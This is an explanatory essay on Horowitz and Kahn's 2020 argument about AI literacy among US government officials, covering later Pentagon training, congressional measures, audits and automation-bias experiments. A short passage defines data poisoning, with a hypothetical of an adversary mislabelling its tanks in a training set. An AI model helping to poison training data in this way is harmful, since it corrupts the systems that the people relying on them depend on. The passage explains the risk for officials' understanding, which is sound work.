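# The AI literacy gap in government: Horowitz and Kahn's argument

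## What the 2020 essay argued, and why it was written

Military commanders, senior civilian officials and congressional staff make most US government decisions about artificial intelligence, though they do not build it. They decide which systems to pay for, how far to trust them and when not to use them. In *The AI Literacy Gap Hobbling American Officialdom* (2020), the political scientists Michael C. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued that these decision-makers had only a rudimentary grasp of the technology, and that teaching them was a separate task from hiring engineers.

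The essay appeared on 14 January 2020 in *War on the Rocks*, an online magazine on national security. Horowitz was then a professor at the University of Pennsylvania and interim director of Perry World House, the university's centre for global affairs, where Kahn was a research fellow. Part of their funding came from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Minerva Research Initiative, which supports social science of interest to the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025). The White House had issued an AI strategy in February 2019 and the Pentagon had set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, so officials in Washington already accepted that AI mattered. Much of the discussion was about how to recruit and keep technical specialists. Horowitz and Kahn agreed that this was critical but thought it left a different problem unaddressed.

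### The commission's call for ideas

Horowitz and Kahn wrote in response to an invitation from the leaders of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Congress had created the commission through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, and asked it how the United States should develop AI for its security and defence needs. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired its fifteen members, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice-chairman. In July 2019 their article *In Search of Ideas* (Work and Schmidt, 2019) asked outsiders for articles on any of five groups of questions. It promised that the commission's staff would read every article published in the series, and that the writers of at least two would get to speak to the commissioners. Many people responded, and RAND (2020), a research organisation, counted ten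 accepted essays by its own researchers, including one by James Ryseff on how the Pentagon could compete with technology companies for talent.

Horowitz and Kahn said that their essay addressed prompt 2(b), which covered what AI expertise the national security workforce needs, how the government should hire and manage qualified people, and how many of them should be in uniform, civilians or contractors. The choice is slightly odd, because the essay answers the questions in prompt 5(b) almost in order: whether it is important to educate government leaders about AI, which leaders, how, and what would follow from failing to do so. But filing it under 2(b) made the point that the "workforce" whose skills the commission was examining includes the generalist who signs off on a system as well as the engineer who builds it.

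The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had already moved some way towards the same view. Its *Interim Report* (2019), published two months before the essay, described a "severe shortage of AI knowledge" in the Pentagon and other parts of government. The commissioners wanted a core of technical experts, but expected most of the workforce to be people who enable or use AI and need to understand its fundamentals. The distinction between experts and informed generalists therefore predated Horowitz and Kahn's January 2020 essay, which was devoted to it.

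### The terms

AI literacy here means understanding what AI systems can and cannot do well enough to make or review decisions about them, without necessarily being able to build them. For example, a general is AI-literate if she can read a contractor's test results for a target-recognition program and ask whether the test images came from the kind of terrain where her troops will use it, even if she has never written code. AI talent means people with the technical skill to build, test or evaluate AI systems. The engineer who ran the contractor's test is an example.

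A general-purpose technology changes many activities. Electricity, the standard example, changed factories, homes and warships. Horowitz and Kahn put AI in this class and warn officials against treating it as a widget to add to existing equipment. The commissioners used the same label in 2019 but later decided it was too weak, writing in their *Final Report Executive Summary* that AI is "not even comparable to a general-purpose technology like electricity".

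The essay's list of technical weaknesses includes brittleness and data poisoning. A brittle system performs well under the conditions it was designed for but tends to fail badly outside them. *Policy Roundtable*, by Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, introduces a set of articles on AI and international security in which the engineer Missy Cummings describes an image-recognition algorithm that was shown ordinary road vehicles, such as a school bus and a fire truck, in unusual poses and mistook them for a punching bag, a parachute or a bobsled. Data poisoning is deliberate sabotage of the examples from which a system learns. An adversary might slip pictures of its own tanks, labelled as lorries, into a training set so that the finished system overlooks tanks.

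The remaining terms describe errors made by people who use these systems. Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, as when an analyst reports a missile launcher that a program has wrongly identified, without looking at the photograph. Algorithm aversion, a term that does not appear in the essay, is rejecting an algorithm's advice when the evidence favours following it. An example is a supply officer who stops using a forecasting program after one badly wrong forecast, even though it has been more accurate than his own estimates all year.

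### The argument, step by step

Horowitz and Kahn do not number their claims, but the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Generalists will make or review most of the government's decisions about AI. That covers funding and operations, ethical limits on use, and judgements about what adversaries are developing.
2. Without baseline knowledge, these officials will not know what questions to ask. They will be unable to tell which of their problems AI could help with, and may be overconfident about what is feasible.
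3. Their mistakes will be costly. Agencies will deploy algorithms that cause more errors and accidents than necessary, put AI in the wrong places, and lose the advantage that the United States hopes to gain from adopting it early.
4. Hiring experts does not cure this, because experts "won't be everywhere at once". An AI specialist on a senior leader's staff can answer a question on demand, but does not prepare the leader for the larger decisions.
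5. The government should therefore educate its decision-makers, and start now, because they are already making choices that will shape what the technology does.

Horowitz and Kahn want government leaders to learn four things about AI. The first is its pitfalls: the difficulty of sharing data, data poisoning, systematic bias in data sets, brittleness, and the possibility of serious accidents. The second is its basic principles, enough to see roughly how algorithms work and where they might fit into an existing institution. The third is a realistic sense of where the technology is heading, so that leaders can plan for it without getting carried away by hype. The fourth is how far other countries have come in developing AI, and how they regulate it, fund it and train people for it. Learning all this takes far less than an engineering degree but a good deal more than a briefing. The essay also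 suggests ways of teaching it, from wargames to university courses. Horowitz and Kahn welcome Section 256, a new legal requirement for an AI education strategy for service members, as a first step that leaves out the civilians who make most policy.

The first step in the argument, that generalists would be in charge of AI in government, is the best supported. Governments have long put generalists in charge of technical matters, and nothing in 2020 suggested that AI would be an exception.

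That same fact raises a doubt about the fourth step. Officials without scientific training already approve drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors on the advice of specialists, so it is unclear why AI should be different. Two replies can be drawn from the essay. First, AI is a general-purpose technology, so decisions about it arise across government, including in offices with no specialist to consult, rather than in one agency that can gather the relevant experts. Second, some AI systems will serve as decision aids, so officials will use the technology as well as oversee it. A minister can approve a reactor without ever operating one, but a commander who reads an algorithm's recommendation must immediately decide how much weight to give it. The second reply seems stronger, since a large enough hiring programme would weaken the first. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence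 later ranked talent higher, calling the talent deficit the greatest impediment to being ready for AI by 2025 in *Technical Talent in Government*, a chapter of its final report.

The second step is an empirical claim, but the essay contains no measurement of what any federal official knew. The one survey it cites, from 2019, found that 91 percent of 300 technology executives and 84 percent of 1,000 members of the public expected AI to be the next technological revolution. Those figures show how important people thought AI was, not how well they understood it. If anything, people who are convinced of AI's importance but vague about how it works are the most exposed to hype. The commission's phrase "severe shortage" is more relevant, but it opens a chapter on training and recruiting talent and covers both missing engineers and uninformed managers. Commissioner Mignon Clyburn later separated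 the two. According to The Well News' *NSCAI Urges Creation of US Digital Service Academy, Digital Reserve Corps*, she said that conversations with hundreds of officials had produced two consistent messages, that the government lacked digital talent and that its leaders needed a proper grasp of AI's potential and limitations. This is useful testimony from people in a position to know, but it does not show how large the gap was or who had it.

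For the third step, Horowitz and Kahn name no accident or failed programme that a better-informed official would have prevented. They also assume that education makes people less overconfident, but a short course could make officials more overconfident by teaching them just enough vocabulary to feel sure. Horowitz and Kahn later studied this question in their own experiments.

### New York City's task force

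The essay's main example comes from outside national security. In December 2017 the New York City Council voted unanimously to create a task force on the algorithms that city agencies use. Horowitz and Kahn quote a council member on why the city needed it: "I don't know what it is. I don't know how it works." They think the case shows that policymakers without technical training are at growing risk of being "black boxed", or shut out from the workings of the systems they are supposed to govern.

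In context the remark means something narrower. James Vacca, a council member from the Bronx and the bill's sponsor, was talking about police staffing. According to Government Technology's *Could New York City's AI Transparency Bill Be a Model*, he believed his two precincts had too few officers, and nobody in the police department had been able to tell him how it set the numbers. Julia Powles, a researcher who had testified on the bill, interviewed him for an article reposted as ArtsJournal's *New York City's Bold, Flawed Attempt to Make Algorithms Accountable* (2017). He told her that a lack of access to basic knowledge "impeded" the council's oversight. Even the amount the city spent on algorithmic services was not readily available to the public, and a course in machine learning would not have given Vacca that figure or explained how the police set staffing numbers.

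His first draft, in August 2017, would have required agencies to publish the source code of systems they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing, and to let the public test those systems. City officials replied that publication would create security risks and help people game the systems; technology companies objected to revealing proprietary code. Richardson (2019), in *Confronting Black Boxes*, a critical account from a coalition of researchers and civil-rights advocates, describes how the bill then changed. A middle draft required the mayor to publish a list of all automated decision systems and their purposes. The final text dropped every disclosure duty and kept only the task force. It passed 47 to 0 and became law in January 2018 without the mayor's signature.

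The task force included experts on AI, among them Jeannette Wing, who had twice headed the computer science department at Carnegie Mellon University, and Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. In April 2019, two other members, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich and the information scientist Solon Barocas, complained to the council that the city had not identified "even a single system" to the task force, despite numerous requests (Stoyanovich and Barocas, 2019, *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*). Members had designed a form, the automated decision system (ADS) Card, to collect information about each system from its developers and operators. The city had the task force abandon the form at the start of 2019, and Stoyanovich and Barocas could not find out why. Richardson recounts that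 at the same hearing, the chairs confirmed that the city did not plan to produce a list of its systems for the task force or for the public.

The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) recorded in its final report that some members saw legal, privacy, proprietary and security obstacles to reviewing real systems. The law's definition of an automated decision system was also so broad that it arguably covered spreadsheets and internet searches, which made it hard to know what to list. The group eventually examined four examples, from the transport, police, education and fire departments. Albert Fox Cahn, who attended early meetings on behalf of a member, wrote in Fast Company's *The first effort to regulate AI was a spectacular failure* that officials withheld performance data and descriptions for dozens of systems. A city spokesman replied, in Nextgov's *New York Just Set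 a 'Dangerous Precedent' on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019), that Cahn had attended three of several dozen sessions and had "completely misrepresented the facts". Cahn's claim about the withheld files rests on his word, but the chairs publicly admitted the refusal to provide a list.

The task force reported in November 2019 without agreeing on what an automated decision system is. It called for a central office to guide agencies and for more public education, but made no specific recommendations for dealing with bias, according to MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*. Mayor Bill de Blasio responded on the day the report was released by creating the post of algorithms management and policy officer (New York City Office of the Mayor, *Mayor de Blasio Signs Executive Order*, 2019). Whittaker told WNYC that the report "could have been written without a task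 force convened" (*New York City Created A Task Force*, 2019). City Hall's spokeswoman pointed to an "overwhelming consensus" on the report's recommendations.

Ignorance played some part. The task force blamed an "absence of a shared language" for slowing it down, since lawyers, engineers and agency staff had to spend time teaching one another their fields, and it advised the city to train agency employees. Stoyanovich said she looked forward to a broad education effort. But the main obstacle was access. The members best equipped to ask good questions asked them repeatedly, and the city did not answer. More teaching would not have settled the dispute over the definition either, because it was only partly about understanding. Whittaker wanted a broad definition because a simple spreadsheet can decide who gets a benefit, while other members feared that such a broad rule would be unworkable.

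All of this was public about eight weeks before the essay came out, yet Horowitz and Kahn mention only the 2017 vote. The full story supports their worry that officials govern through systems they cannot see into, but it complicates their argument by suggesting that knowledge without authority does little to solve the problem. Stoyanovich and Barocas drew that conclusion themselves and asked the council to amend the law so that members could demand the information.

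### Can education change an organisation?

Early in the essay, Horowitz and Kahn quote Schmidt, who said in 2018 that the Pentagon's problem was adopting innovations, not coming up with them. They add that research on military innovation consistently finds that success depends more on organisational change and bureaucratic politics than on inventing the technology. Yet they prescribe education, and it is not obvious why a better-informed general would speed up adoption if rules, budgets and rivalries between offices are what hold it back.

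In its interim report, the commission traced delays in fielding AI almost entirely to policy and process in the purchasing system. It described an application that might take two weeks to write, then over six months to get permission to use the necessary data, another six months to a year to get approval to run on an existing network, and several more months for each round of updates. These delays could occur even if everyone involved understood AI.

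Strictly, there is no contradiction, because the research that Horowitz and Kahn cite contrasts organisational change with invention, not with knowledge. On the most charitable reading, education comes first and has its effect through reorganisation, because leaders who understand the technology can see which rules and structures hinder its use and can change them. Horowitz and Kahn come close to saying this in their conclusion, where they want leaders to understand algorithms so that they are "able to make the organizational shifts necessary". The commissioners made the same connection when they called for leaders who can "go beyond talking points and reshape their organizations".

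This reading also assumes that informed leaders will have the power to change the rules and a reason to make the effort. Completing a course does not provide either. The Department of Defense's *Campaign for an AI Ready Force* calls for incentives that encourage leaders to take managed risks and push through bureaucratic inertia, which would be unnecessary if understanding were enough.

The tension also affects only one of the essay's two aims, quick adoption. Horowitz and Kahn also want adoption to be safe, and the two aims can conflict. An official who knows that AI systems can be brittle may refuse to deploy one outside the setting it was built for. That decision slows adoption but needs no reorganisation, and it may be where literacy has its most direct effect.

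## The remedies it proposed and what the government did by the end of 2024

Horowitz and Kahn wanted the teaching to start at once, though some of what they proposed would take decades to work. Horowitz and Kahn sort their remedies loosely by time horizon:

- In the short term, officials would take part in wargames and simulations, which the national security community already knows how to run, and read "crash course" handbooks written for senior leaders. They would study cases in which AI had succeeded and failed, learn about automation bias and take a basic "coding 101". Some would attend executive courses at civilian universities such as Stanford. Others would take courses designed for national security, where the use of force raises ethical problems of its own. One example was the programme for congressional staff that Ben Buchanan and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology ran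 at Georgetown University.
- In the medium term, every senior leader's staff would include at least one person with AI expertise. The government would also train, select and promote people who know AI earlier in their careers, much as it had brought in engineers in the late nineteenth and mid-twentieth centuries.
- In the long term, schools and universities would teach science and mathematics better, so that future leaders would need less catching up.

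Horowitz and Kahn do not rank these remedies or estimate their cost. The training against automation bias has the clearest purpose because it targets a specific error. "Coding 101" is harder to justify for people who will never build a system, since a general who can write a short program is not obviously better at interpreting a contractor's test results.

Several of the ideas were circulating before January 2020. The Defense Innovation Board, a Department of Defense advisory panel, had called for an "AI ready force" in October 2019, and Section 256 was already law. So a later measure that resembles one of the remedies is not evidence that the essay influenced anyone.

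### The Pentagon's education strategy

Section 256 gave the secretary of defense 270 days to send Congress a strategy for teaching AI to "service members in relevant occupational fields" and a plan to carry it out. Congress listed the subjects: the design of AI systems, software coding, military applications, the effect of AI on strategy and doctrine, how machine learning and neural networks reach decisions, ethics, the biases and weaknesses of AI, and its opportunities and risks. The list covers much of what Horowitz and Kahn wanted leaders to learn, but it omits automation bias and the progress of other countries. A final clause let the secretary add subjects.

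In September 2020 the Department of Defense delivered its *Artificial Intelligence Education Strategy*. The department covered more people than the law required, including reservists and civilian employees in every career field, because it reasoned that technical and non-technical staff have to work together. This closed the gap that Horowitz and Kahn had found in Section 256 within the Pentagon, but the strategy did not cover civilians in the State Department, the White House or Congress.

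Horowitz and Kahn treat education and hiring as separate tasks, but the Pentagon treated education partly as a substitute for hiring. Its planners assumed that they could not compete with industry for large numbers of experienced AI specialists and would have to train the people they had. Much of the strategy therefore aims to turn existing staff into AI talent.

The planners divided the workforce into six groups, which they called archetypes, according to what each would do with AI.

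| Group | Who belongs to it | What training should enable them to do |
|---|---|---|
| Lead AI | Generals, admirals and senior civilian executives | Recognise possible uses, set a direction, decide how to deploy AI ethically |
| Drive AI | Managers of purchasing, staffing, technology and products | Choose a team, weigh up possible uses, start and run an AI project |
| Create AI | Researchers, engineers, testers and data scientists | Build AI systems and deploy them on a large scale |
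| Embed AI | Technicians who work alongside users | Prepare data and fix faults in the field |
| Facilitate AI | Product owners, interface designers and other technical staff | Explain users' needs to developers and build them into the product |
| Employ AI | Most of the workforce, from pilots to doctors and lawyers | Interpret a system's output and use it in decisions |

Lead and Employ are mainly about literacy, and Create is about talent. The other groups need some of both.

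The department gave priority to senior leaders and the teams that build AI products. It wanted leaders to understand what AI could do for defence, how to write policies on AI and data, how to use expert staff, and how to allocate money and manage change. It also wanted them to "be inspired by AI and able to inspire the organization". The strategy's main objective was to speed up the delivery of AI, and informed leaders were supposed to create demand for it. Horowitz and Kahn wanted that too, but they thought it equally important that leaders understand the pitfalls.

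The courses for these leaders were short. In June 2022, about two dozen generals, admirals and senior civilians attended the first three-day executive course, which the Naval Postgraduate School, Stanford and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit developed (Schehl, 2022, *NPS, Partners Develop Executive Course on AI/ML Foundations for Senior Leaders*). By then the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had become part of a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). According to CDAO's *FY 2023 Training Catalog* (2023), senior leaders would do three to eight hours of reading, then spend two or three days in a classroom. They would learn how obtaining and cleaning data affects a project's cost, how to judge a proposed use against AI's benefits and limitations, and what the Pentagon's ethical principles require.

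The catalogue lists seven sessions that year for the most senior group and four more for colonels and their equivalents. If each of the seven drew as many people as the 2022 course, about 170 leaders would have attended. In 2020 the department had estimated the Lead group at fewer than 1,000 officers and between 1,000 and 10,000 civilians. At 170 a year, training even 1,000 people, the low end of that estimate, would take about six years.

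To control costs, the department planned to wait to teach end users, who made up most of its workforce, about each AI system until they received it. This is sensible if the training does arrive with the system, because people can then practise on the tool whose errors they have to catch.

In October 2020, the first pilot taught 84 procurement and requirements staff about AI and how to specify and buy it. It was planned to last six weeks, far longer than the later course for generals, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD Pushes Ahead on Training, Global Norms for Artificial Intelligence*. By early 2022 the pilots covered thousands of employees and ranged from an introductory course with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to coding bootcamps. Greg Allen, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's head of policy, expected hundreds of thousands of people, out of nearly three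 million, to receive some training eventually. According to DefenseScoop's *JAIC piloting artificial intelligence education for DOD*, his evidence that the pilots worked was that former participants reported using what they had learned. Some of the teaching later became routine. In August 2024 the Defense Acquisition University (DAU) was advertising a 12-hour AI credential, which DAU (2024) described as suitable for technical and non-technical staff.

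The department planned to judge the education programme in three ways. For adoption, it would count the people who enrolled and finished. For effectiveness, it would compare test scores before and after training, ask participants and their organisations whether they were satisfied, and record the cost per person. For value, it would measure the number of AI applications the Pentagon delivered, the number of its organisations that had delivered one, and the share of graduates in jobs involving AI.

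The tests come closest to measuring literacy, but none of the measures would show whether a trained official makes better decisions. The number of applications delivered could even mislead, because a commander who learns enough to reject a brittle system has used the training well but does not add to that number.

### The commission, Congress and the White House

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence supplied some of the evidence the essay lacks in its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), published two months after the essay. Its staff had interviewed numerous officials, across departments and levels of seniority, who would "freely admit they do not understand basic AI concepts". The commissioners added that many government employees learned about AI mostly from media accounts, which often overstated what it could do. They gave no figures, but officials' own admissions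 are stronger evidence than a general impression that officials are ignorant.

The commissioners wanted compulsory yearly training at the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security for five years, at an initial cost of $20 million for each department. It would cover machine learning, data management, the limitations of AI, reasoning with probabilities, and ethics. They expected resistance, since the Army had recently cut its compulsory courses to make more time for combat training, but they argued that not knowing the basics of AI harmed readiness more than one annual course would. They also wanted to reward people who voluntarily completed approved online courses with a 72-hour pass for those in uniform and eight hours' leave for civilians, up to once a quarter.

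Both proposals would build literacy and resemble the essay's short-term courses. But the compulsory training was for end users who collect and manage data, while Horowitz and Kahn were mainly concerned with the people who set policy.

To help the government recruit talent, the commissioners also proposed a short course on software and AI for the people who hire specialists in those fields. They had found that the hiring process sometimes rejected celebrated hackers and AI practitioners as underqualified, partly because personnel staff could not interpret their experience. A fifth of the people who hire these specialists would have to pass the course in the first year, and the share would rise by ten percentage points a year to 80 percent. Horowitz and Kahn do not suggest such a course, but it fits their reasoning well, because a personnel officer who cannot recognise AI skills is a generalist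 making a consequential decision about AI.

Only one of the eight headings in the commission's workforce chapter dealt mainly with baseline understanding. Most of the others covered recruiting and identifying specialists, through measures such as faster security clearances, portfolios in place of CVs, and scholarships. Congress took an interest quickly. At a House Armed Services subcommittee hearing in September 2020, the chairman, James Langevin, said the House version of the next defence authorisation bill carried eleven provisions drawn from the commission's recommendations (*Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort*, 2021). Most of them came from the workforce chapter.

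The commission's final report, in March 2021, gave even more prominence to talent. It proposed a degree-granting academy to train digital staff for the government and a reserve corps of civilian technologists who would work for the government part-time. The commission warned that national security agencies "need more digital experts now" (quoted in Gehlhaus, Hodge and colleagues, *The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce*, 2021). The academy and the corps would have served the essay's medium-term aim of getting people who know AI into government early. The commission still named a digitally literate workforce as one of the conditions for being "AI-ready" by 2025.

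The clearest AI literacy measure of the period was the AI Training Act, which became law in October 2022. It required the White House Office of Management and Budget to provide AI training for executive branch staff who buy and manage technology. The course had to explain how AI works, its potential benefits to the government, its risks and how to reduce them, and where the technology is heading, including the implications for national security. These topics are close to Horowitz and Kahn's own list, except for developments abroad, and the course is the kind of specialised training they recommended. It reached beyond the Pentagon, but it was for procurement and programme staff, not the senior officials who decide how to use the systems those staff buy. To evaluate the course, Congress asked only for a way to measure participation and collect feedback.

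President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which his successor revoked in January 2025, included both hiring and training measures. The hiring provisions, which were more detailed, set up a task force on AI talent and directed agencies to bring in specialists through faster hiring procedures and existing technology fellowships. The order also directed agencies to provide or expand AI training for employees, managers and leaders, including those in policy, legal and procurement jobs. This matched the essay's case for literacy, though each agency could decide how much training was enough. The order also led to a chief AI officer in each agency, a role similar to the AI expert on a leader's staff, except that each officer served a whole agency.

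### Borrowed experts in Congress

Members of Congress have small staffs and limited budgets, so outside organisations often pay for fellowships that place expert advisers in their offices. These fellowships are a quick way to put an AI expert on every leader's team, as the essay proposes, at no cost to the office. The member may also learn from the expert.

In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, was paying AI fellows who worked in congressional offices and federal agencies. Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that treats catastrophic risk from AI as a priority. Critics objected that the fellows brought their funder's priorities into Congress. They feared that lawmakers would focus on speculative disasters at the expense of present harms such as biased algorithms, and would favour licensing rules that suited the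 largest AI companies. Horizon and Open Philanthropy rejected the charge. Horizon said that it did not choose fellows for their policy views and that the fellows answered to the offices they served.

The objection applies even to fellows who act in good faith, because a fellow who follows instructions scrupulously can still influence which problems seem urgent to an office with no other source of technical advice. But the critics did not show that any fellow had changed a particular bill in the funder's favour, and an office that refuses outside fellows may have to rely on lobbyists instead. The dispute strengthens Horowitz and Kahn's case that an expert on the staff is not enough, because a member who doesn't understand the basics of AI has to take an adviser's concerns on trust, even when they are one-sided.

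### What the auditors found

In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs needed AI skills. When the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center interviewed 16 Pentagon organisations in 2021, 11 said they had not begun to plan for an AI workforce, partly because they lacked a definition. By August 2023 the department had approved five types of AI job, each with its own code. It had not told anyone to enter the codes in its personnel systems or to set qualifications for the jobs, and it had no timetable for doing so. Officials wanted to wait for government-wide guidance from the Office of Personnel Management, but the auditors thought this wait was unnecessary.

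GAO made three recommendations, and the Pentagon partially agreed with them. As of September 2025, the date of the latest published update, none was closed:

- The recommendation to assign responsibility for defining and identifying the workforce was open. The Pentagon expected to finish this work by the end of March 2027.
- The recommendation to set a timetable was also open. The Pentagon had promised to code the jobs by September 2026, but said that it needed more money to carry out the recommendation in full.
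- The recommendation to bring the department's personnel plan into line with its other plans was partially addressed. The new plan included pilot schemes for recruiting AI talent, but the department's documents still used inconsistent terms.

Poor record-keeping may explain part of the apparent shortage of AI talent. Gehlhaus and colleagues interviewed 31 experts, most of them in the armed services, analysed civilian personnel data, and concluded that the Pentagon already employed more AI talent than its leaders realised. Each service had its own way of finding these people, and some relied on word of mouth. The department's 2020 strategy had made certifying and tracking AI talent one of its four priorities, and the audit shows that it was well behind on that commitment.

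The audit shows much less about literacy. The five job types cover people who do AI work, so a general who had taken a three-day course would not be counted, however good the course was. The auditors did not test what officials knew, but they found that the Pentagon's performance plan listed AI expertise and literacy as a major management challenge, while its personnel plan did not mention the problem.

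In November 2024, the Pentagon's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) published an evaluation of work on AI strategy, policy and purchasing by the CDAO, the office in charge. The evaluators found that the CDAO was overdue with a plan for carrying out the Pentagon's 2023 AI adoption strategy and with a department-wide AI policy. Without these documents, other parts of the Pentagon did not know exactly what the CDAO was responsible for, and DoD OIG reported confusion between it and the department's chief information office. The CDAO handed over the finished plan shortly before the report came out, and according to Federal News Network it has since completed a directive setting out its role.

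This office ran the senior leaders' courses, so its unclear authority may have made training harder to coordinate. But the inspector general did not examine the courses, and the overdue plan was for adopting AI, not teaching it. Neither audit established how many senior leaders had completed a course, how much they remembered a year later, or whether they bought and used AI any differently afterwards. The Pentagon has left part of the work of measuring results to individual units. CDAO's *Workforce Training*, a self-assessment guide, includes a question about how units measure the effectiveness of their AI training.

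## Experiments on whether knowing about AI improves judgement, 2021 to 2026

Horowitz and Kahn's essay assumes that officials who understand AI will make better decisions about it. Since 2020 several researchers, including Horowitz and Kahn, have collected evidence on this assumption. Very little of it comes from federal officials, and none of the main studies compared people who were given a course on AI with people who were not.

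### What officials report about themselves

For *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* (2021), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed a representative sample of 690 American local officials in October 2020, with an average age between 55 and 60. Officials who used AI more tended to approve of it more. Horowitz and Kahn scored each official's AI use from 0 to 3, based on whether the official used AI at home or at work and whether they used services such as Netflix that recommend films or music. Each extra point was associated with an increase in support of 0.235 points for self-driving cars and 0.165 points for autonomous surgery, on a five-point scale. Heavier users were also more likely to approve of five of nine other uses, including disaster planning, answering emergency calls and military surveillance. There was no significant link for prison sentencing, the use of military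 force or facial recognition, although the abstract lists facial recognition among the uses with a link.

This is weak evidence about literacy, since a person can watch Netflix every night without knowing how it chooses films. People who understand AI less may even use it more. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) gave 401 online workers a 17-question test on AI and found that those who scored lower reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months. Approval is also a poor measure of good judgement, because an AI-literate official should approve of some uses and reject others.

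For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected local officials in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Across the two surveys, 52 percent said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI in their position, and 30 percent said they would. Hatz and colleagues concluded that the surge of attention to AI had not yet made local officials more confident, and they recommended training.

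The essay had no figure of this kind. But Hatz and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to state or federal policymakers, and their survey measured how informed people felt, not how much they knew. It therefore cannot identify officials who wrongly believe they are well informed. Those officials are more worrying than the ones who know they lack knowledge, because they are less likely to ask for help.

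### The aircraft experiment

After studying opinions, Horowitz and Kahn tested behaviour. Their *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024, describes an experiment with 9,016 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether a military aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. Soldiers face versions of this task, and in 2003 failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

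Participants began with five practice rounds, which had no time limit and told them at once whether they were right. They then played ten real rounds, five easier and five harder. A typical round went like this:

1. The participant had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft as friendly or enemy.
2. An adviser gave its own identification. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the instructions described it either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong.
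3. The participant kept the first answer or switched to the other one.

In some rounds, which served as a control, no advice came and the participant could not switch.

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learned more about it. People who knew nothing about AI would distrust it. People who knew a little would overrate their own understanding (the Dunning–Kruger effect) and rely on AI too much. People who knew a lot would rely on it about as much as was warranted.

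To test this, Horowitz and Kahn built an AI Background Index, which runs from 0 to 1. Knowledge makes up a fifth of the score and comes from two quiz questions, one of which asks for the main types of machine learning. Familiarity, meaning how much a person has heard or read about AI, makes up two-fifths. Experience makes up the other two-fifths and covers programming and the use of applications that the person recognises as AI. The index therefore measures contact with AI more than understanding of it. They gave knowledge the smallest weight because the quiz was hard; only 25 participants got both questions completely right.

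The results matched the predicted shape. In Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model, people at the bottom of the index switched their answers after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent partway up the index, then fell to 16 percent at the top.

The model's coefficients show where the curve turns. It is a logit model, which predicts the logarithm of the odds that a person will switch. If *x* is the person's index score, the part of the formula that depends on the index is:

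1.289*x* − 1.547*x*²

This expression peaks where its slope, 1.289 − 3.094*x*, equals zero, which happens when *x* is about 0.42. The average participant scored 0.23, so for most people in the experiment, a slightly higher score went with more reliance on AI.

The evidence for the falling part of the curve is weaker than for the rising part. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so relatively few were past the turning point. The formula gives 16 percent only for a score of 1, which nobody reached. For 0.86, the highest score in the article's summary statistics, it gives about 19 percent, almost the same as for complete novices. The location of the peak is also uncertain, because the unadjusted switching rates peak at a score of about 0.22.

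Switching can be the right decision, as when a participant mistakes an enemy aircraft for a friendly one, gets correct advice and switches. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so it may have been sensible for them to defer to an adviser with some training. The 20, 25 and 16 percent figures therefore measure reliance on AI, but not how much of that reliance was automation bias.

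The article's appendix comes closer to measuring judgement by comparing switches that corrected a mistake with switches that replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of corrections rose from about half to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased. This is the article's best evidence that people who know more about AI use its advice better. The reason is unclear, since knowing about machine learning does not help anyone identify an aircraft, and people with more AI background may have been better at the task.

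### Could a short course do harm?

The curve suggests that a little training could make a wary general too ready to trust an algorithm, which would complicate the essay's argument. If the Pentagon's short course for senior leaders moved a complete novice from 0 to 0.4 on the index, the model would predict a rise in reliance on AI from 20 percent to 25 percent.

Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one moment and did not teach them about AI. Someone who has picked up a little about AI from the news may differ in many ways from someone who has taken a course. The parts of the index also showed different patterns. As familiarity increased, switching rose from 19 to 29 percent, then fell to 22. As quiz knowledge increased, it rose only from 22 to 25 percent, then fell to 16. Having heard a lot about AI was associated with a much larger increase in reliance than knowing some facts about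 it, although so few people did well on the quiz that the results for the highest scores are based on very little data.

Some extra reliance may also be an improvement, because novices who reject good advice make mistakes too. A course that corrected this would raise the switching rate.

The objection therefore applies most to courses that mainly make people comfortable with AI through vocabulary, demonstrations and success stories. It applies less to the training on automation bias that the essay recommends, particularly if officials practise on a system that is sometimes wrong. The aircraft task would be an inexpensive way to test a course. Half of an incoming class could do the task before the course and half afterwards, and the instructors could compare how often each group followed wrong advice and rejected right advice.

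### The West Point comparison

In May 2025 researchers ran the same experiment with cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, who will become Army officers. The researchers invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, which students in every field take, and offered a small amount of course credit for taking part. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets with 702 members of the public from the 2022 experiment who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

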